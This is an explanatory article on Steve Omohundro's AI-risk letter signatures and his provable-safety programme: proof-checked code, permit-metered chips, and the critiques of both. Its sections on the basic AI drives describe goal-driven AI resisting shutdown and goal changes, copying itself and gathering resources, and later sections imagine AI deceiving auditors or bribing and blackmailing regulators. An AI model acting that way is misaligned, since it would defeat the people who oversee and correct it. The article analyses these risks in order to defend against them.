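# Steve Omohundro and the AI risk open letters and statements he signed

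## What Omohundro signed and what he means by provable safety

Steve Omohundro is an American AI researcher, best known for arguing that machines built to pursue a goal will tend to gather resources and resist shutdown. As a remedy, he has proposed provable safety, which means that people should run powerful AI only under limits that have been mathematically proven to work. Between 2015 and 2023 he signed four open letters and statements about the risks of AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised two of them. Founders of AI and robotics companies addressed another to the United Nations, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), also a nonprofit, published the most recent.

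| Text | Date | Organiser | Request | Omohundro's listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 research letter | January 2015 | FLI | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | AI researcher |
| 2017 weapons letter | August 2017 | Founders of AI and robotics companies | UN action against the dangers of lethal autonomous weapons | Founder and president, Possibility Research |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | FLI | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | CEO, Beneficial AI Research |
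| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | CAIS | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Research scientist, Beneficial AI Research |

The evidence that Omohundro signed comes from copies of the four texts. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists him among its prominent signatories. Its web page now bears the date 28 October 2015, though the letter first circulated in January. The Dutch government's official publications include a copy of *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, which lists him under the United States. The pause letter used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, as its benchmark. The source for his signature is *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, a reprint on the trade site EMSNow that includes the leading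 signatories. For the extinction statement, the source is a copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* from 31 May 2023, a day after publication.

Omohundro's listed titles vary mostly with the audience. The 2017 letter was written on behalf of companies, so its signatories are listed as founders and executives. CAIS sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures" and put Omohundro with the scientists. He probably did not step down as chief executive in the ten weeks between the two 2023 texts, because a later article about his work in The Decoder, a technology news site, still called him founder and CEO of Beneficial AI Research.

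Omohundro's signatures are probably genuine. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) confirms each published name by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a vetting team review the list. It marks a name as "verified" only after direct contact with the person or a public declaration by them. CAIS collected names through a form on its site, and the 2017 letter has no note on how anyone checked its list. Omohundro's other work also makes a false entry unlikely. FLI interviewed him for about two hours in *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), and he wrote a paper with its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, that cites the extinction statement as a serious warning.

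A signature shows that a person agreed with a text, but not why, and it does not commit them to the other signatories' views. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, both signed in 2015, though they disagree about most questions in the field. Sam Altman signed the extinction statement as chief executive of OpenAI, one of the companies that the pause letter's signatories had asked, two months earlier, to stop training larger models. Omohundro has given no known public explanation of why he signed any of the four, so his reasons must be inferred from his other work.

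It is unconfirmed whether Omohundro signed several related texts, including the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s July 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons and its *AI Principles*, the 2017 Asilomar list that about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have endorsed. Also unconfirmed is FLI's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition, until certain conditions are met, on AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. The lack of a confirmed listing is not evidence that he refused to sign.

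### From physics to the basic AI drives

Omohundro earned degrees in physics and mathematics at Stanford and a doctorate in physics at Berkeley. He then taught computer science at the University of Illinois and later worked on generative models at Meta, according to the career summary for the podcast episode *Provably safe AGI, with Steve Omohundro*, from London Futurists. In December 2024, on StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, he said he had worked in AI for forty years and had thought it an unabashed good for the first half of that time. About twenty years before that interview, he began to ask what would happen if the field succeeded, and in 2008 he published his best-known paper, "The Basic AI Drives". London Futurists dates the idea to his Illinois years, but his own dating fits the paper better. The Future of Life Institute gave the *Future Of Life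 Award 2024* to Omohundro, Batya Friedman and, posthumously, James Moor for laying the foundations of computer ethics and AI safety.

A basic AI drive is an aim that helps a machine reach almost any goal, so that a designer who never asked for it may get it anyway. Omohundro's usual illustration is a machine with the single goal of playing good chess. He was already using it in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), where he warned that a chess robot would resist shutdown unless its designers took great care. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced each drive to a single inference:

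- A machine that is off plays no chess, so it should try to stay on.
- More resources allow better chess, so it should try to get more resources.
- A new goal would mean less chess, so it should resist any change to its goal.
- Copies of the machine can play more chess, so it should make copies.
- Better algorithms produce better chess, so it should improve its own.

Every line has the same form. If an action raises the chance of reaching the goal, a system that chooses actions by that standard will take it. The inference doesn't require emotion, an evolved survival instinct or ill will. This is Omohundro's answer to critics who accuse him of treating machines as people. He applies the same logic to companies, committees and bacteria, and exempts only what he calls "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. How strongly a real system follows this logic depends on whether it has a stable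 goal and can predict the consequences of its actions, both of which the inference assumes.

In the 2016 post, Omohundro wanted a science of goal-driven systems and an engineering discipline for designing safe goals. He did not ask people to stop building autonomous machines, and he had seen no evidence that aligning goals with human values was extremely hard. He did warn that simple fixes tend to recreate the same incentives in a more complicated form. In 2023 he instead emphasized limits that hold whatever goals the machine has, though he traces that approach to a paper he wrote in 2013.

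### Why proof

On 7 May 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement, he spoke at an MIT conference on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. In his summary of the talk, *Provably Safe AGI*, Omohundro (2023) called current methods of alignment (training a system to behave as people want) very important but too "soft" to give "hard" guarantees of safety.

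Omohundro's paper with Tegmark, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), followed in September and explained what "soft" means. In the main alignment method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers built a model of what people prefer and tuned the network towards it. This makes bad behaviour rarer, but Tegmark and Omohundro objected that it gives little protection against an adversary who looks for the exceptions. They cited a theoretical result that any process which weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it leaves a model open to hostile prompts. They also pointed to open models, which anyone can download and retrain for any purpose. Testing has a similar weakness, because it can reveal problems but cannot prove that there are none.

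Their standard therefore requires a safeguard to hold against an opponent more intelligent than its designers. Such an opponent could manipulate people's beliefs and manufacture evidence, but it could not make a false theorem true or break the laws of physics. Omohundro told StarTalk that these are the only two constraints a sufficiently powerful AI certainly cannot subvert. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) likewise explained that by "provable" he meant that physical law makes the harm impossible, not that a judge would be persuaded.

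Tegmark and Omohundro add a more formal argument from Gödel's completeness theorem (a separate result from his famous incompleteness theorems). The theorem states that any sentence true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If the axioms describe a computer exactly, and the sentence "this machine never releases its keys" has no proof, then some course of events consistent with the description leads the machine to release its keys, and a capable enough adversary may find it. The reasoning is sound for an exact description of a finite machine, but it doesn't guarantee that a proof, if one exists, is short enough for anyone to find. A device with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so a proof that worked through them one by one would be useless. A system without a known proof may still be safe, but its owners have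 no guarantee that it is.

### From specification to hardware

The scheme begins with a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep writing the specifications, with AI helping them notice omissions. Some specifications are short, such as "nobody can gain access to this computer without valid credentials". Tegmark and Omohundro offer no formal version of "don't harm humans", and they argue that work can proceed without one, because security flaws in ordinary software, power grids and laboratories are already dangerous and much easier to describe.

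An AI then searches for a design that does the job, together with a proof that the design meets the specification. In software, the result is proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it complies. The computer scientist George Necula proposed the idea in the 1990s. People have written such proofs by hand for the core of the seL4 operating system, but this took what Omohundro and his co-author call "gargantuan effort". They need proofs quickly and for a large share of the world's infrastructure, so they rely on AI to do the proving.

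The finished program would generally not be a neural network, which they acknowledge is a controversial claim. Networks are good at learning because training can improve them through small adjustments to their parameters, while a search through all possible Python programs can't be guided that way. Once training has found a good algorithm, however, ordinary code might run it just as efficiently and would be far easier to verify. To get the algorithm out of the network, a language model could write down what it has learned as a program, much as a physicist turns a feel for falling objects into an equation. Or a second AI, with access to every connection in the first, could extract the algorithm by mechanistic interpretability. They worry that the first method may work only for an AI that already matches people at most tasks, by which time it could be too late. Extracting the algorithm is the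 most speculative part of the paper's plan, because every leading AI system in 2023 was a neural network and nobody had turned one of that size into readable code.

The next step is to check the proof, and the whole plan depends on this being easier than finding one. A proof is a string of symbols in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length, so with two symbols a search for a proof of length n faces 2ⁿ candidates. A checker only has to read the proof through once. The verifier for Metamath, a database of formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

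The search can also get much easier when a prover splits the problem. Suppose a proof of 40 symbols splits into two independent halves of 20. Searching blindly for each half separately covers 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ strings, about 2.1 million, instead of the 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, needed for the whole. Programmers already work this way when they build software out of small functions and convince themselves that each one is right. This is part of why Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to get good at proving programs correct. In his May talk, Omohundro could point to a 2022 result in which a system from Meta proved 82.6% of a held-out set of Metamath theorems.

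Because checking a proof is so simple, nobody has to trust the AI that found it, which may be deceptive or too complicated for anyone to understand. If the proof contains a false step, the checker rejects it, and the only loss is time. People have to understand only the specification and the checker's few hundred lines of code. In the proposed scheme, AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker. Critics of formal verification mostly question the specification and how well a mathematical model matches the physical world.

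The last step is to build the limits into hardware, since a proof requirement achieves nothing if an attacker can run unproven code on another machine. Tegmark and Omohundro propose processors that cannot run a program unless it carries a valid proof that it complies with agreed safety standards. An operating system could record which programs had passed, so each would need checking only once. They compare this to requiring drug companies to satisfy a regulator before selling a medicine, except that the chip would enforce the rule automatically. Sensors would detect tampering and trigger the deletion of the device's cryptographic keys. The protections would apply first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

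They illustrate the layers with a terrorist group that wants to release an engineered virus. Under their scheme, the AI that designs molecules would produce only designs proven safe for people, and the processors would not run an uncertified replacement for that AI. DNA synthesis machines would need a proof of safety before making the sequence, and drones would need one before taking off to spread it. An attacker would have to defeat every layer. But each proof requires a formal definition of a safe molecule or a safe flight, and defining a safe molecule is itself a research problem.

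### A chip that runs on permits

The paper's method is most workable in one proposal, because that proposal needs no definition of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro describe processors that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, a "crypto drip", to keep operating. They credit the idea to Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and one permit covers 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, enough for an hour at full speed. The permit is a short message containing the chip's identity, a serial number, the operation budget and an expiry time two hours after issue. A regulator signs it digitally with a secret key. The chip holds only the matching public key, which can verify a signature but not create one. When a permit arrives, the chip checks the signature, identity, serial number and time, then sets a counter to the budget.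 Each operation lowers the counter by one, and the chip stops when the counter reaches zero or the permit expires.

A data centre with 10,000 such chips running at full speed uses 240,000 permits a day. If the regulator stops issuing them at noon, every chip is idle by two o'clock because the permits expire. If they didn't expire, an operator who had stored 720 permits for each chip could carry on for thirty days after the cut-off. Tegmark and Omohundro liken short-lived permits to the rare chemical that some laboratory bacteria need to survive, which they can't get if they escape.

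The specification is short. The chip performs no operations while the counter is at zero or after its most recently loaded permit has expired. The counter rises only when the chip receives a correctly signed, unexpired permit that names that chip and has a serial number it has not used before. An AI could propose a circuit and a proof that the circuit obeys these rules, and a small checker could confirm the proof. No program running on the chip, however intelligent, could then keep it running without permits.

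The proof would cover only the circuit's design. The factory would still have to build that circuit correctly, the clock would have to keep accurate time even if someone tried to set it back, and the signature scheme would have to resist new attacks. Omohundro has said that a working quantum computer would break much of the public-key cryptography in use today. A permit limits how much the chip computes but not what it computes, so the regulator still has to decide which projects deserve permits.

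A chess machine like the one in Omohundro's example gains by staying on. If it cannot get past the circuit, it can only get more permits through the regulator's staff, who hold the signing key. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be capable of persuasion, bribery and blackmail, so they do not want small groups of people to have sole control of dangerous equipment. They would write the conditions for each dangerous action into secure hardware and allow changes only through a fixed procedure, such as a vote.

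## The 2015 letter's call for research and the place of proof in it

The signers of the 2015 research letter recommend only more research on making AI robust and beneficial. They state the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They expect great benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty, and mention "potential pitfalls" without describing any. They do not call for a halt or a ban, and they do not estimate the risk.

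The letter grew out of a conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it for FLI on 11 January. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge counted just over 70 signers that day (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter the following winter, and the counter on FLI's page now stands at 11,251. Omohundro is 29th of about 110 names in the magazine's list of the earliest signers, so he was probably among the first 70.

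Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is missing from that early list and comes last among FLI's prominent signers, which suggests that he joined later. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, also signed, as did LeCun and Yudkowsky. People with such different views could all sign because the letter commits them only to the view that safety research is important and can start now. Someone who expects AI to go well can accept that, and someone who expects a catastrophe can treat it as a bare minimum. We can therefore infer little about Omohundro's views from his signature. The research document that FLI attached to the letter is a better guide to how his views fit with it.

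### Building the system right and building the right system

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the Future of Life Institute's research document with Daniel Dewey of Oxford and Max Tegmark. Their examples of useful research range from forecasting the job market to deciding who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. For computer scientists, they set out four questions:

- Verification: how can people prove that a system satisfies its formal requirements? ("Did I build the system right?")
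- Validity: how can they make sure that a system which meets its requirements has no unwanted behaviour? ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security: how can they stop unauthorised people from manipulating it?
- Control: how can they keep meaningful control of it once it is running?

The gap between verification and validity matters most for Omohundro's programme. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a theorem can be true and still fail to protect people if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement.

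Russell, Dewey and Tegmark illustrate a wrong requirement ψ with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. Suppose the robot has an hour to clean a floor with 50 grams of dirt on it. If it cleans the floor once and stops, it scores 50 grams. If it tips the dirt back out and starts again every six minutes, it scores 500. A proof that the second strategy scores higher would be correct, but that strategy would leave the floor dirty for most of the hour. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Nobody can prove in general that a requirement is the right one, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check it against.

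### Formal methods in the research document

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark were hopeful about formal verification, citing the seL4 operating system and HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to build software with strong guarantees. They expected engineers to combine proofs about separate components into guarantees for very large systems. They also wanted a theory linking formal specifications to physical states, which might make it possible to show rigorously that a system cannot take certain actions. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed something similar eight years later.

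They also acknowledged that designers know only part of the environment in which a robot will operate, and that a system that learns is harder to verify than one with fixed code. Learning theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε", but they tend to require far too much data. For a learner that picks one rule from a finite set H and fits all its training examples, a standard bound requires (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. A tiny neural network with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22,000. To be 99% sure of an error rate below one in a million, its designers would need about 22 billion examples. The guarantee would still cover only new cases drawn at random from the same source as the training data, not cases chosen by an attacker.

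A self-improving AI also has no obvious way to prove that a successor with similar reasoning is reliable, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Omohundro's later scheme avoids part of this difficulty because the small program that checks the proofs stays the same while the AI changes.

The document cites Omohundro three times, each time in its discussion of control and for a 2007 talk on self-improving AI. The citations support the claims that capable systems may become hard to control and that they will tend to avoid interruption and acquire resources. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark relied on his account of the danger but did not cite him on verification. They suggested responding to these tendencies with research on "corrigible" systems, whose goals or decision procedures would give them no reason to resist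 shutdown.

The 2015 letter is the closest of the four texts to Omohundro's position, but he goes well beyond it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark called verification desirable "when possible" for safety-critical systems, and listed it as one line of research among many. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro argued that proof is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Tegmark co-wrote both documents, so his position moved at least as far as Omohundro's did.

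A year later Omohundro put his name to a broader programme. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, summarised its design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The design has three parts:

- a safety specification, which states the property that people want
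- a world model, which predicts what would follow from each output of the AI
- a verifier, which checks the output against the specification, using the world model

Critics have concentrated on the first two, which correspond to ψ and φ in the 2015 document. Dalrymple and colleagues also accepted that other approaches might provide such guarantees, a weaker claim than the one Omohundro had made with Tegmark.

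### Can anyone specify harm?

Andrew Dickson pressed this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), using the example of a machine that makes DNA. To prove that a sequence is harmless, people would need an exact definition of harm and a way to predict everything the sequence might do. It might encode a new virus, or someone might insert it into a human cell. Misinformation looks even harder to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

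One commenter on Dickson's essay called part of this a straw man, because the proposals include much narrower specifications, such as a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro has given a similar answer. He says that in his and Tegmark's proposal, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesizer makes nothing else. The synthesizer would not have to work out which DNA is safe.

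This is a good answer for DNA machines, but it leaves the difficult judgement to a committee. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it, and its proof will still be valid. A strict list also stops researchers from making anything new until the board has reviewed it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made a related point in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*. He challenged readers to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without also blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research. A list of permitted outputs would hardly work for a chatbot, because people use chatbots to get answers that nobody has written in advance.

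### Proofs about a model of the world

Even if the specification is correct, φ may not be true. Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that software bugs would not make the lander fail. They had no such proof about the landing itself or about a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

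Biology is harder still. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation of a single, very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both signed the 2015 letter, also doubt that AI can be proven safe. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject waiting for a proof that a superintelligence will be good. They argue that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because the people who wrote it might be wrong about how the world works.

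In the discussion of his essay with Goldhaber, Omohundro himself described a case in which φ fails. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which attackers can use to steal cryptographic keys. A proof about the software would normally assume that memory keeps what the program writes to it, and Rowhammer makes this false. Omohundro's remedy is to extend the formal model down to the electromagnetic and material physics of the chip. That would deal with Rowhammer, but the proof would then rest on assumptions about how the factory made the chip, which an attacker might also break.

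Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model predicts only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and the safety limit is 60, a proof that covers every value below 50 is enough. This also answers Dickson's complaint that nobody can measure the starting state of the world completely, since a bound doesn't need complete data. In case the model is wrong, she suggests a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup system when they diverge. A guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a proof that the chance of exceeding a limit is at most 1%.

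Her reply is convincing for machines that engineers understand well enough to set such bounds. It helps much less with a new virus, because any range of outcomes wide enough to be certain to contain the real one would include severe illness. A verifier relying on that range would have to reject every unfamiliar sequence. The monitor is also of little use against harm that nobody can reverse once it has begun.

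### Large neural networks

The research document already warned that nobody could be highly confident that a learning system would meet its design criteria in realistic conditions. One way to prove something about a network is to follow a range of possible inputs through its calculations and bound the output. Omohundro used the function f(x) = x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1, to explain why these bounds can be too wide. The answer is always 0, but a method that treats the two x's as separate numbers has to allow for 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, so it gives a range from −1 to 1.

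Splitting the input range narrows the bounds. Treating 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 separately gives bounds of −0.5 to 0.5, and using ten pieces gives −0.1 to 0.1. But the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of 10 inputs into 10 pieces produces 10 billion combinations. Another commenter argued that for a language model with 405 billion parameters, the bounds would be too wide to mean anything.

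Omohundro largely concedes the point but says his approach doesn't need proofs about the large network. The network can compute in any way, but before it acts in a dangerous setting it must produce a simpler program or control policy, along with a proof that the program or policy meets the safety requirements. If it can't, he says, it "has no business taking actions" there. The commenter thought this rule would make AI hopelessly uncompetitive if it applied to every potentially dangerous use. Hatfield-Dodds made the same complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on the safety of general AI systems.

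So Omohundro's answer replaces a mathematical problem with an economic one. That is reasonable for a power station's control system, where an operator can accept a narrower program in return for a guarantee. It is much harder to accept for a general assistant, which is useful because it can handle requests that nobody anticipated. In his answers to Dickson, Omohundro emphasized infrastructure: software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, and hardware that puts hard limits on an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself.

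### What cheaper proofs change

The programme depends on AI to write most of the proofs. On StarTalk in December 2024, two years ago this month, Omohundro said that several groups were building "superhuman mathematicians" and that he was hopeful about the next two or three years.

In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark described "vericoding", in which an AI writes a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a language built for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Success at automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. His team was also working on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal.

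These results weaken the objection that proofs take too much work, but they do little to answer the objections about specifications and world models. A vericoding score measures how many programs meet their specifications, not whether the specifications are right. Even superhuman skill at mathematics would not ensure that they are. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The specification fits on one line, mathematicians all agree on it, and the proof makes no assumptions about the physical world. AI might also come to help with specifications and world models, but success at proving theorems is only weak evidence that it will.

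Proofs that are easy to produce also have no effect until people use them. Goldhaber and Omohundro described a hopeful scenario in which AI would start replacing flawed code with verified code in 2025 and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. That has not happened. A commenter had warned that the slow part would be getting programmers to change their habits and upgrading physical infrastructure. Omohundro replied that programmers would only need to see why verification matters and have AI do it, though he suspected that a big shift would come only after AI caused disasters.

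One project on their list, a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick, would directly test the physical side of the programme. Hatfield-Dodds bet Goldhaber $10,000 to $1,000 that it wouldn't succeed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, at the end of 2026, there is no formally verified design or fewer than three working copies of the lock. Goldhaber wins if the lock exists and experts have tried and failed to pick it by the end of 2027. At those odds Goldhaber needed about a 9% chance of success to break even. He later put his chance below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had.

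## Calls for restraint in 2017 and 2023

In 2017, founders of companies developing technology that armies might turn into autonomous weapons signed *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. They published it on the day a UN expert group on such weapons was due to meet for the first time, a meeting cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions. The founders urged governments to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse of the weapons and avoid their destabilising effects, but left governments to work out how.

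The founders mostly feared what people would do with the weapons. They warned that despots and terrorists could use them against civilians, and that hackers could take them over. Verified software could help against hackers, but a weapon that provably obeys its owner would also be useful to a despot. The founders also warned that autonomous wars might move too fast for people to follow. This is closer to a loss of control, but they did not suggest that the weapons would develop their own aims. In September 2026, at a New York forum co-sponsored by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), ministers and UN officials were still urging states to start negotiating a binding treaty.

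### The terms of the pause letter

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023 and made the news a week later, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) page now shows 31,810. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signers first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. FLI does not name Omohundro among the people it consulted, so the wording is weak evidence of his own views.

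The signers' main complaint was that companies were racing to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. They wanted developers to build powerful AI only once there was good reason to be confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. The greater the possible effects, the more confidence they required. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) sets out these terms:

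- All AI labs should take part. In practice this meant the few companies able to train the largest models.
- They should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. FLI later suggested measuring power by the amount of computation in a training run.
- The pause should start immediately, last at least six months and be public and verifiable.
- If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.
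- Labs and independent experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing and overseeing them.
- Other AI research could continue, especially work on making existing systems safer and easier to interpret.

The signers also wanted developers to help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research. FLI conceded that this would take longer than six months. Of these requests, tracking computing power is closest to Omohundro's proposals for hardware, but none mentions formal verification.

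### Reasonable doubt and mathematical proof

The signers wanted protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal law. FLI's footnote cites as a precedent the OECD's AI principles, under which AI systems must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". That test is looser because it allows some risk as reasonable.

Under the pause letter, outside auditors would judge a system from evidence, whereas a mathematical proof is deduced from stated assumptions. A system can pass either test and fail the other, as two hypothetical insulin pumps show.

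A neural network controls the first pump. Auditors simulate 3 million days of use and see no dangerous dose. If the chance of a dangerous dose on any day is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent days is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when pn = 3. The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million days, and they might reasonably approve the pump. But they haven't proved that it is safe, because some rare sequence of readings may still trigger a fatal dose, and an attacker who finds that sequence can use it at will.

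The second pump runs a short program that stops the insulin whenever the sensor reads below 80. Its designers assume the sensor is never off by more than 10. They prove that the pump gives no insulin when the patient's true level is below 70, since the reading must then be below 80. Auditors discover that one sensor in fifty drifts upwards by 30. With one of those sensors, a patient at 55 would get a reading of 85, and the pump would keep delivering insulin. The theorem is still correct, but no sensible auditor would approve the pump, because the assumption about the sensor is false.

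For a medical device, the auditors' test may well be better than proof. Omohundro's case for proof is strongest when the system being tested is an adversary that might behave well only while auditors are watching. Even a regulator that required proofs would need something like the reasonable-doubt standard to judge the proofs' assumptions.

### Delay as a way to buy time

Omohundro may have signed partly because a delay would give researchers time to build tools for proving that a powerful AI would stay within its limits. Nobody could yet prove this, and companies were making AI more powerful faster than researchers were building the tools. This is an inference from his views on proof in his other work.

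A six-month pause could have given time to agree on rules, which FLI said it hoped for, but not to carry out Omohundro's programme. If labs had stopped when the letter became news, the pause would have ended in late September 2023. *Provably safe systems*, which Tegmark and Omohundro published that same month, was a research plan, and most of the tools had yet to be built. Omohundro could still have thought a short pause better than none, or expected it to lead to a longer one.

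Another difficulty is that his method depends on stronger AI. He told StarTalk in December 2024 that people would need AI to design the hardware that constrains AI, and that this work "builds on top of AI, so we need them both". Halting all AI research would have delayed the mathematical systems he was counting on.

The exemption for other AI work largely answers this. Researchers could have kept training specialised theorem provers, as long as they were less powerful than GPT-4. The answer is weaker for a long pause, because the success rates for verified programs that Tegmark reported in 2025 came from general language models, many of them more capable than GPT-4. The AI researcher Henry Kautz also doubted that any halt would stay narrow. He predicted that a government moratorium would lead to years of lost funding for AI research in the United States and Europe, while China carried on,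 in a comment on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *If AI scaling is to be shut down*.

So the inference is plausible but far from certain, and other signers' reasons suggest further caution. In 2023, two computer scientists from MIT interviewed and surveyed 37 expert signers about why they had signed. Most agreed with the spirit of the letter, but many neither expected nor wanted a pause, and many were not mainly worried about human extinction. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, while others wanted to push regulators to act or to correct the public's picture of AI. Their worries included misinformation, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of large technology companies. All 37 thought that companies were releasing advanced AI dangerously fast.

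The study covers 37 people, about 0.1% of the signers on FLI's page, so it cannot establish how common each motive was among the rest. It does show that even experts signed for very different reasons, some unrelated to the pause itself.

### What Omohundro has said about restraint

Omohundro's remarks on StarTalk, 21 months after the pause letter, are better evidence of his views on slowing AI. If he were "king of the world", he said, he would allow AI systems only as tools for solving human problems. He would not give them agency, the ability to pursue aims on their own, or let them take over large systems. He expected AI capable of acting on the basic drives within a year or two. He thought people might want to build more independent machines in the long run but were nowhere near able to handle them.

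This rule would divide AI systems differently from the pause letter, which based its limit on how powerful a model is. Under the letter, a company could have turned GPT-4 into an autonomous agent but could not have trained a more powerful model, even one that only checked engineers' designs. Omohundro's rule would forbid the agent and allow the design checker. A person could support both rules, favoring a pause because nobody yet knows how to keep a powerful model from becoming an agent. But a limit on agency is closer to what Omohundro has said he wants.

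He doubted that rules alone would be enough. People had downloaded openly available models hundreds of millions of times, he said, so one had to assume that every hostile group had them. A pause on training would not affect those copies. He therefore wanted hardware controls, and permit-controlled chips are one design for these. He took some comfort from the cost of computing, since a leading AI chip then sold for about $30,000 and companies were discussing trillion-dollar data centres, which very few organisations could afford. But he noted that China had apparently obtained such chips despite an American embargo.

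Omohundro was least hopeful about incentives. He described how OpenAI began as a nonprofit focused on safety and became more commercial, after which some of its researchers left to found Anthropic, which was also becoming more commercial. Everybody wants safety, he said, but commercial, political and military forces all push people to move faster. These pressures are a reason to expect that companies would not pause voluntarily, and a reason to favour a pause that binds every leading company, since a cautious company that stops alone falls behind. FLI made much the same argument in 2023, when it suggested that the labs might welcome a pause if all of them had to join.

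### How anyone would know when to resume

Aaronson was spending the year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety, when the pause letter came out. He thought extreme caution about AI was far from absurd, but he asked the signers whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press or the internet, and whether they had been mocking GPT as unimpressive until the week before. He also asked why the pause should last six months and how anyone would know that it was safe to resume.

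Omohundro has a good answer to two of these objections. A printing press does not choose actions to reach a goal, so his argument about basic drives doesn't apply to it. He had also been warning about capable AI since 2008, so signing was not a sudden change of mind. He has no better answer than the other signers on the length of the pause.

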